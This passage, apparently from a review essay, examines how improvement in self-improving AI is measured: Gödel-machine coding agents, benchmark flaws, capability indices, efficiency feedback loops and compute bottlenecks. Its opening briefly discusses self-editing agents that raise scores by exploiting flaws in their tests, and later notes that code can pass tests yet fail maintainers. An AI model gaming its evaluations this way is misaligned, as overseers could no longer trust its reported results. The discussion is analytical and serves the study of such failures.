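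These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Selection favours whatever raises the score, and a flaw in the test may be easier to find than a better way of doing the work. The obvious defence is to hide the deciding test from the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Even a hidden test becomes less useful with repeated use, because each decision is another chance for a change to score well by luck. Statistical rules can limit this problem. Chen and colleagues report that in live experiments one such rule cut the share of false promotions to zero, from up to 20.7% under existing methods.

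### Judging an agent by its descendants

If better programmers are better self-improvers, an agent's own score should predict how good its descendants become. Wang and colleagues, whose Huxley-Gödel Machine first appeared in October 2025, tested this. After each run, they recorded the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself, and compared it with the measure the machine had used to choose parents.

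In the Darwin machine, the correlation between an agent's own score and its descendants' success was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-editing coding agent, the correlations were 0.444 and 0.274. A correlation of 0.3 means that agents' own scores account for about 9% of the variation in how well their best descendants do, so the scores are a weak guide, though better than none.

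Wang and colleagues replaced it with a measure that pools the results of an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two descendants pass 5 and 4. A and its descendants together pass 15 of 30 tests, so A's clade estimate is 0.50. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two descendants pass 7 and 8, so its clade estimate is 19/30, or about 0.63. B is the better parent by clade estimate, even though A's own score is higher.

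To choose an agent, the machine draws a random number for each one from a distribution that centres near the agent's estimate and narrows as results accumulate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. It can therefore pick an agent with few results even if that agent's estimate isn't the highest. A separate rule determines whether the machine creates a new agent or tests an existing one. The machine creates a new agent only if the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

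The clade estimate correlated with descendants' success at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot, even after the researchers left out results that would have revealed the answer. They also proved that a machine could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew the expected score of the best agent each clade would eventually contain. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, and searching for proofs uses no resources.

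The Huxley machine reached 56.7% on the SWE-bench subset and the Darwin machine reached 53.3%, starting from the same first agent and with the same limit of 800 task attempts. The difference is two tasks in 60, which is weak evidence of a better agent. The saving in computing time was clearer, at 517 allocated CPU-hours against 1,231, although some of it came from running jobs in parallel more efficiently. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that was not used in the search. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for the leading human-designed agent using the same language model. It solved only one more task than the human-designed agent, so the two performed about equally well.

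The clade estimate is a better guide to which agents deserve more edits, but it does not isolate skill at making edits. A child inherits its parent's code, so a clade may score well because it started from a good program. A new agent has no descendants, so the machine can evaluate it only on that agent's own results. The estimate also relies on the descendants' benchmark scores, so any fault in the benchmark carries over to it.

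### Self-modifying agents in 2026

The Darwin and Huxley machines usually base each edit on one failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the editing agent make comparisons. The agent can compare its own logs from two different tasks, which helps to distinguish a general weakness from a one-off failure, or compare its log from one task with that of an agent from another branch of the tree. These logs already exist, so the comparisons require no extra tests.

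Scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen with each machine, but the starting scores have risen as well:

| Machine | Model doing the tasks | First agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin, original run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin, run by Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Huxley | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley, run by Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 73.3% |
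| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The original Darwin run used up to 200 tasks, and the others used 60. The Mendel machine's best agent scores 28 points above the original Darwin machine's best agent, but the Mendel machine's first agent already scored 18 points above it. Comparisons between machines are fair only when the model, the first agent and the budget are the same. On that basis, the Mendel machine leads the Huxley machine by three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, where both started at 50.8%, it leads by more, with 93.2% against 77.9%.

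Liu and colleagues then tested the agents developed on Polyglot on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger repositories. The first agent scored 16.7%, and the Mendel agent scored 26.7%. The Huxley agent, which had improved greatly on Polyglot, scored 13.3%, slightly worse than the first agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could make only a limited number of independent runs because the experiments were expensive.

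Other work in 2026 tries to improve the improvement process itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin machine so that agents can also change how they improve themselves, and applies it outside coding, for example to grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its agents developed ways to track their performance and pass knowledge between generations without being instructed to. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a component that learns to predict the effect of an edit before the agent makes it. Over 40 generations on coding tasks, the average descendant solved 29.5% of ten preliminary tasks, compared with 17.0% for Hyperagents (both figures are medians across runs). This average is more informative here than the best descendant's score because one lucky agent cannot raise it much.

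Evidence of recursion remains much scarcer than evidence of better agents. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, available by mid-October 2026, whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. About 60% reported results on tasks not used in selection, and 22% tested the outcomes of two or more complete runs. An AI assistant did most of the initial coding. In a random sample coded by people, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four ran a swap test.

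### What a passed test is worth

Most of these machines rely on SWE-bench Verified, and two reasons to doubt what its scores mean emerged in 2026. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the software projects' maintainers would not merge about half of the changes by recent AI agents that pass the benchmark's tests. The tests check whether the fault is gone, but a maintainer also has to look after the code afterwards and may reject a change that is hard to read or breaks something the tests do not cover.

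This affects claims of improvement only if the share of passing changes that maintainers would accept differs between systems. If an old agent passes 40% of the tests and its successor passes 60%, and maintainers would accept half of the passing changes from each, the successor still solves one and a half times as many tasks acceptably. But suppose a loop that selects for passed tests raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% while the acceptable share of passing changes falls from 50% to 40%. The share of tasks with an acceptable solution then falls from 25% to 24%, even though the pass rate has risen. METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. They might do so with better prompting or with human feedback, which a maintainer would normally give.

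In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in 2024, had lost its value. The research group Epoch AI gives two reasons on its page about the benchmark (September 2026): models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These faults push scores in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. A model that remembers a published fix scores higher without being more skilful, while a faulty test lowers a competent agent's score. If 10% of the tests reject correct work, an agent that solves every problem properly scores 90%. It can score higher only by producing the specific solutions those tests accept, which is easiest for a model that has seen them. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that a model remembers more published solutions.

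The results of the Darwin and Huxley machines are less vulnerable to the first fault than comparisons between different language models. The model stays the same throughout a run, so the first and last agents can draw on the same memorized material. A new scaffold could still help the model use that material, so Wang and colleagues also tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent problems. With a newer language model, the agent solved 27.0% of the problems, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

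### Joining many benchmarks

When developers retire a benchmark, or when new models reach its test ceiling, the level of ability above which it no longer tells systems apart, it stops connecting old systems with new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a method for joining benchmarks together. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability score estimated from many benchmarks at once. The method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

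score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, a_b, is high if the benchmark's tasks are similarly hard, because scores then rise steeply once a model reaches that level.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3, the formula predicts these scores:

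| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 23% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, but it is obvious only on the middle benchmark. Someone with only the easy test would conclude that AI had barely improved between the two models.

The method can also compare models that have never taken the same test. If models A and B took one benchmark and B and C took another, B's results link the two benchmarks' difficulties, which puts A and C on one scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses different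 units, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse. If a successor is better at coding but worse at understanding images, the change in its index depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI has included. The choice of benchmarks has the same role here as the choice of reference machine in universal intelligence. Epoch AI also cautions that three of its measures of progress concentrate on programming and mathematics,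 where companies can train models directly because computers can easily check the answers. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

The index works well for ranking successive models from the same laboratory, and a steady rise is good evidence that the models are getting better at what the benchmarks cover. But it cannot show whether a model's gain came from its predecessor's help or from more chips or staff.

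### Skill bought with data and practice

The AI researcher François Chollet raises an objection that would apply even to a large set of faultless benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a high score on a task is evidence of skill, and that developers can increase skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. With unlimited amounts of either, a system can do well at any number of tasks and still be unable to cope with a new one. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

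For example, suppose one system solves 80% of a set of puzzles after practising on 100 of them, and another solves 80% after practising on 10,000. Both get the same benchmark score, but the first ranks higher under Chollet's definition if they started with the same knowledge. This difference matters for recursive self-improvement because a laboratory that raises scores by collecting more practice material has to collect more for the next kind of task. If a successor learns from fewer examples, the gain carries over to tasks nobody has thought of yet, including the research needed to build the next system.

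A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but not that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to how Chollet put his definition of intelligence into practice. His ARC-AGI tests consist of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory, and they may measure a talent for that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A defender of ordinary benchmarks can add that the user of a coding agent wants working code and has no reason to care how much practice the agent needed. If the work of improving AI systems is mostly familiar programming tasks, skill gained through extensive practice at those tasks may be enough to speed it up.

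Chollet's definition is also harder to apply, because an examiner has to know what a system had learned before the test, and companies rarely disclose their training data in full. This is less of a problem for self-modifying agents that keep the same language model, since everything they have learned since the start of the run is in the logs. Wang and colleagues gave the Darwin and Huxley machines the same first agent and at most 800 task attempts, so they measured something close to what Chollet asks for, which is how much skill each procedure could gain from a fixed amount of experience.

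## The view that improvement is more computing power, or better use of it

Chollet judges a system by how much experience it needs to learn a skill. Another common view is that a later system is better if it uses more computing power or gets more out of the same amount. Researchers can count chips, operations and dollars for any laboratory in any year, and unlike test scores, these quantities have no maximum.

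The view combines three claims: that improvement is more hardware, that it is faster hardware, and that it is better use of the same hardware. Suppose a program takes an hour to check a proof on one chip. Its owner could get ten proofs an hour by adding nine more chips, by replacing the chip with one that runs ten times as fast, or by having a programmer rewrite the program to need a tenth of the operations. But extra chips do not shorten the wait for any one proof, and only the rewrite changes the program.

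### Speed and intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sets out an old argument that speed alone could produce runaway acceleration. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AI systems running on those computers do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … approaches 4, so speed would become infinite within four years. Hutter expects physics to prevent a literal infinity, but he mainly asks whether anyone would become more intelligent in the process.

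He imagines a society of minds that run as software in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, because their thoughts take as many of their own seconds as before. If they can see the physical world, it appears to slow down.

To people outside, by contrast, the society at first seems to speed up, and they can record its activity and play it back slowly. Eventually their recorders can't keep up. Hutter adds that a society which compresses its information well would look like random noise, because perfectly compressed data has no visible pattern. A huge increase in speed could therefore occur without anyone, inside or outside, recognising an intelligence explosion.

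The extra computing power could instead go to more inhabitants. Each would have the same amount as before, so individual intelligence would stay bounded. The society might invent things faster, and one could see it as a single, cleverer organism, as people sometimes see an ant colony. But Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

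Faster thinking helps a mind more when its surroundings do not speed up too. It can then think longer between observations, like a chess player who has an hour for a move instead of a minute. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. But a doctor who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the blood test, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much a mind can learn by thinking about a fixed amount of information.

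Some tasks also have a best possible performance. A simple program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that it can only play faster. Chess has a perfect strategy, but finding it by complete search is beyond any practical computer, so more computing power can keep bringing a program closer to perfect play. Whether this counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. If perfect play scores 1 on a scale I, a program that goes from 0.9 to 0.99 has gained little, but on the scale 1/(1 − I) it has gone from 10 to 100. Hutter finds the original scale, I, more plausible.

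He leaves open whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent, and observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. The question matters less for recursive self-improvement, because a faster AI researcher finishes designing its successor sooner whether or not it counts as more intelligent, provided the work depends on thinking and not on experiments that faster thinking can't speed up.

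### Algorithmic efficiency

The standard measure of better use of computing power is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model that once took 1,000 units of computation to train now takes 100, efficiency has risen tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

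Because the measure holds ability fixed and compares the computation needed to reach it, nobody has to decide how much better one ability is than another, but the measure also doesn't register a system's first success at something new. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, separate efficiency improvements, which let a system do roughly the same things with less computation, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or do old ones better. They concede that the boundary is blurred. A laboratory that makes training ten times as efficient can train last year's model with a tenth of the computation, or use its full computing budget to train a larger model with abilities that last year's lacked.

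Developers also measure how efficiently a finished model runs. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to run an image-recognition system at constant accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. In a laboratory that uses AI systems as researchers, this efficiency determines how many of them can work at once on the same chips.

### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to ask when gains in efficiency would speed up further gains. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input. In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which researchers add to it, and C is the capability of AI systems.

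Efficiency affects its own growth through two loops. In the self-feedback loop, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. They usually make them harder, because researchers take the easy ideas first. In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then help to find better algorithms. The strength of the core loop is the product of its two elasticities, and the total is:

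total elasticity = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

Each ε is the elasticity of the first quantity in the brackets with respect to the second. With human labour and chips held constant, progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1 and slows if it is below 1. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ/A, which rises only if a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%.

Suppose the self-feedback elasticity is 0.6, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.6%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The core loop is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding the self-feedback elasticity gives a total of 0.9, so growth fades. If AI systems become more useful in research, so that the 0.5% rises to 0.8%, the core loop is 0.48 and the total is 1.08, so growth accelerates.

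The difference builds up slowly. With constant elasticities, ten doublings of efficiency would roughly halve the growth rate in the fading case and raise it by about 74% in the accelerating one. Efficiency rises about a thousandfold in both cases, so a fading process can still change a great deal.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar threshold independently. His "recursive reproduction number" works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

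R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and use in the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

In Burtsev's basic model, R does not depend on the general pace of research. A laboratory that doubles its chips or staff may progress much faster while each improvement still has a shrinking effect on the next. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence for or against recursion. Even when progress is slow, R may already have passed 1, because this can happen well before any acceleration is visible.

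Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories. Suppose two of them each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain 0.4 from each other's. Neither reaches 1 alone, but their combined number is 1.1. AI could therefore improve itself at an increasing rate across an industry even if it could not do so within any one company alone.

### Bottlenecks and narrow gains

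The elasticities need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the core loop could weaken if laboratories run short of human researchers, data, or chips for training, experiments or running AI researchers. AI is also likely to help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose building a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. When that process becomes ten times as efficient, the total computation falls from 100 units to 55. When it becomes a hundred times as efficient, the total is 50.5. Overall efficiency can never quite double, so the apparent acceleration is temporary.

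Spurts of improvement seem most likely where results are easy to check. People can quickly confirm that a new version of a program runs faster and gives the same output, but confirming that a new kind of neural network will work well at full size takes far more resources. Some of the easily checked work also offers only limited gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

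The core loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which determine what AI can contribute to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating efficiency. A system might keep getting better at speeding up training code while improving only slowly at managing a building site.

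Broad capabilities also accelerate only if their response to efficiency gains does not weaken too quickly. The model accounts for this by adding a term to the total elasticity. If that total is 1.08 and the percentage effect of efficiency on broad capability falls by 0.1% for each 1% rise in efficiency, the total for broad capability is 0.98, so algorithmic progress accelerates but progress in broad capabilities does not. Cunningham and colleagues admit that real abilities do not divide so neatly, and that narrow progress could spill over into broad capabilities, for instance if a system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Still, a person who measures efficiency and a person who measures usefulness could disagree about whether the same laboratory's improvement is accelerating.

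### How strong the loop is

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume it rises about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The condition therefore holds if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

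They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive overall. In the later Anthropic survey, staff put the gain at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

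This suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough, but the shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and an engineer's productivity is only part of research effort, so the true figure may be well below 9%. However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful in research, so the latest point was probably worth more than the first.

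The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year, instead of threefold, when all parts of development are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is more useful for showing what laboratories need to measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

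### More copies or more abilities

In 2012, Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms. Economists have since tried to work out what such an explosion would require. Many of their models treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

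Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, so a gain in efficiency is like having more copies of the same researcher.

More copies of an AI system are of limited use while people still have to do some of the tasks. Tadepalli estimates how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. On that estimate, unlimited computing power would multiply research output by about 6 if AI could do half the tasks, and by about 370 if it could do 90%. Greater capability without greater efficiency is also limited, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Research can therefore accelerate on fixed hardware only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

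Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1:

| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return through efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Return through capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

In simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, progress accelerated in 49% of cases. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth. Published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten.

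These results are consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because the loop could be too weak in 2026 and strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI had recently been helping research enough for progress to accelerate immediately. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have so far. But Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out limits on training and experiments, so it can't show whether either would be a bottleneck.

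### Grasp and grind

None of these models specifies when a system itself has become better at making improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) addresses this by counting the work, or computation, behind each success. A system's "grasp" of a task is the performance it can reach at each limit on work, given a fixed amount of outside information. A system with little grasp may still succeed through "grind", which means doing a great deal of work.

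For example, suppose two systems get these scores on the same task:

| | 10 units of work | 100 units of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 60% | 80% |
| New system | 80% | 85% |

Increasing the old system's budget from 10 units to 100 raises its score from 60% to 80%, but its row in the table does not change, because the extra computation only moves the system along the same profile. The new system has greater grasp because it scores 80% with only 10 units. Training can produce this kind of change, and so can storing a result so the system doesn't have to repeat a calculation.

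Outside information has to stay fixed because a hint can replace work. A program that searches for a secret 20-bit string by trying every possibility may need 1,048,576 tests. If someone supplies the first ten bits, it needs at most 1,024. An examiner who ignored the hint would mistake the reduction for an improvement in the program.

Reliability also matters. Suppose two models use the same amount of computation per attempt at a question, but one answers correctly 10% of the time and the other 40%. To have a 90% or better chance of getting a right answer, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. If we measured only whether each model can answer the question, we would rate them equal.

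Adding AI agents often makes a system faster but less efficient. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's results on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. To reach the same score, four agents used about twice as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as a single agent, and sixteen agents used about twice as many as four did. Measured by token use, the larger teams have less grasp of the task.

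Sunehag then applies the idea to the task of producing a better system. Recursive gain occurs when a system helps to build a successor that needs less work than its producer for a comparable improvement, or that gets a larger improvement from the same budget. In the first case:

w(successor, q) < w(producer, q)

Here w is the least work each needs for an improvement of size q. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a chain of systems, each helping to produce the next.

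This criterion excludes gains that come only from more computation. Suppose a system needs 1,000 units of work to make an improvement of a certain size. If its successor has ten times as many chips and makes a comparable improvement in a tenth of the time, but still needs 1,000 units, there is no recursive gain. There would be a gain if the successor needed only 700 units.

The earlier system must also contribute to making its successor. Sunehag requires that changing some part of the earlier system would have changed how the successor was made, which excludes a better system that engineers built without using the earlier one.

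The criterion's weak point is the word "comparable". Raising a success rate from 50% to 55% and raising it from 94% to 99% are both gains of five percentage points, but the first removes a tenth of the failures and the second removes five sixths. An examiner has to decide whether these improvements are the same size before comparing the work behind them. Sunehag's framework requires the examiner to fix a rule for this in advance but doesn't supply one.

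Recursive gain is also different from faster progress. If human effort is the main constraint, a laboratory can finish each new system sooner by handing work to machines, even if the total amount of work rises. Suppose one improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of machine work, and the next takes 20 and 10,000. The laboratory can supply 10 hours of human work and 2,000 hours of machine work a day, and the two can run in parallel. The first improvement takes ten days and the second takes five, so progress doubles in speed even though machine work rises tenfold.

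### Is hardware part of the system?

Under Sunehag's criterion, as under Yampolskiy's rule, extra hardware alone does not count as recursive improvement. The objection in both cases is that hardware is an input, not an ability.

However, AI systems can help to pay for their own hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable systems bring in more revenue, companies spend it on chips and data, and these raise capability again. They say this is clearly happening at individual companies. The loop already counts as recursive self-improvement on the loosest definition, because the system's work helped to produce a better one.

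The objection still has force, because any profitable business, such as a chain of coffee shops, could buy the same chips and improve the next model just as much. The case is different if an AI system designs a more efficient chip, as Yampolskiy's rule allows. Whether that is a gain in grasp depends on where the examiner draws the boundary of the system and on whether work is measured in operations, energy or money. If the chip performs the same operations with half the electricity, the work is unchanged when measured in operations but halved when measured in kilowatt-hours.

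### Gains that depend on scale

A more damaging objection is that figures for algorithmic efficiency, such as "three times a year", don't describe algorithms alone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that such a figure depends heavily on how much computation a laboratory uses.

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the training of language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the ones they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with published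 estimates for innovations they did not test, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. The Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM in language models, has a greater advantage as computation grows. In one comparison, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gain from all the innovations is a factor of about 3,360. This figure is less certain than the measurements, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and a small error in the estimated trend becomes a large one at full scale. But the experiments directly showed that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

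Efficiency can therefore appear to rise when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a laboratory trains the same modern design every year, each time with more computation. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. The apparent progress in algorithms in the first comparison comes from using more computing power and choosing an old model as the baseline.

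This matters for any prediction of self-improvement on fixed hardware. If past gains in efficiency required ever larger budgets, they may stop when the budget stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possibility with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training computation, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, has no effect. AI researchers could then keep discovering better algorithms, but nobody would have the chips to use them.

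Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is reasonable, but it is a prediction about research that has mostly not happened. Eth and Davidson, though more optimistic about acceleration, raise the concern that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale, and a laboratory with fixed hardware would have no new scales to turn to.

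### When experiments are the limit

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If every new algorithm requires a large experiment, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

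They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how readily a firm replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of computing power eventually limits progress. In that case, under their model, progress could accelerate on fixed hardware only if it would also do so with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, which they find fairly implausible.

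The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power depended on how computing input was measured. Using the amount of computing power gave 2.58, which made the two strong substitutes. Using the number of experiments on models close in size to the leading ones gave −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two measures differ because leading models keep growing. If a laboratory gets ten times as much computing power and its models become ten times as large, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before.

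Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. They also had to assume that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, and therefore that the number of full-size experiments never changed. This assumption affects the pessimistic estimate most.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the need to run experiments might not stop progress from accelerating. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. AI systems doing the research could catch design errors before a run starts and end the run once the answer is clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Eth and Davidson concede that if useful experiments must grow along with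 the leading models, greater efficiency will not increase the number of experiments.

They also raise the problem that training a new system can take months. A laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. But the part of the gain used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so progress accelerates less.

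Eth and Davidson estimate how many times software doubles in efficiency or ability when total research effort doubles. The threshold for acceleration is again 1. Their best guess is about 1 to 4 before accounting for fixed hardware, and about 0.5 to 2 after. They put the chance of acceleration at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can already do all the research and that the number of chips stays constant.

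More recent evidence favours the sceptics, at least for the agents of mid-2026. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. The test covered only one task, and better agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

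Researchers could test the bottleneck directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but expect it to be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

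## The view that improvement is evolutionary fitness

On the fourth view, a later system is better than an earlier one if it is fitter. A system's fitness is its expected success at surviving and leaving copies in a given environment, relative to competitors. This view doesn't require anyone to decide whose results are better, as a laboratory must when it compares research teams.

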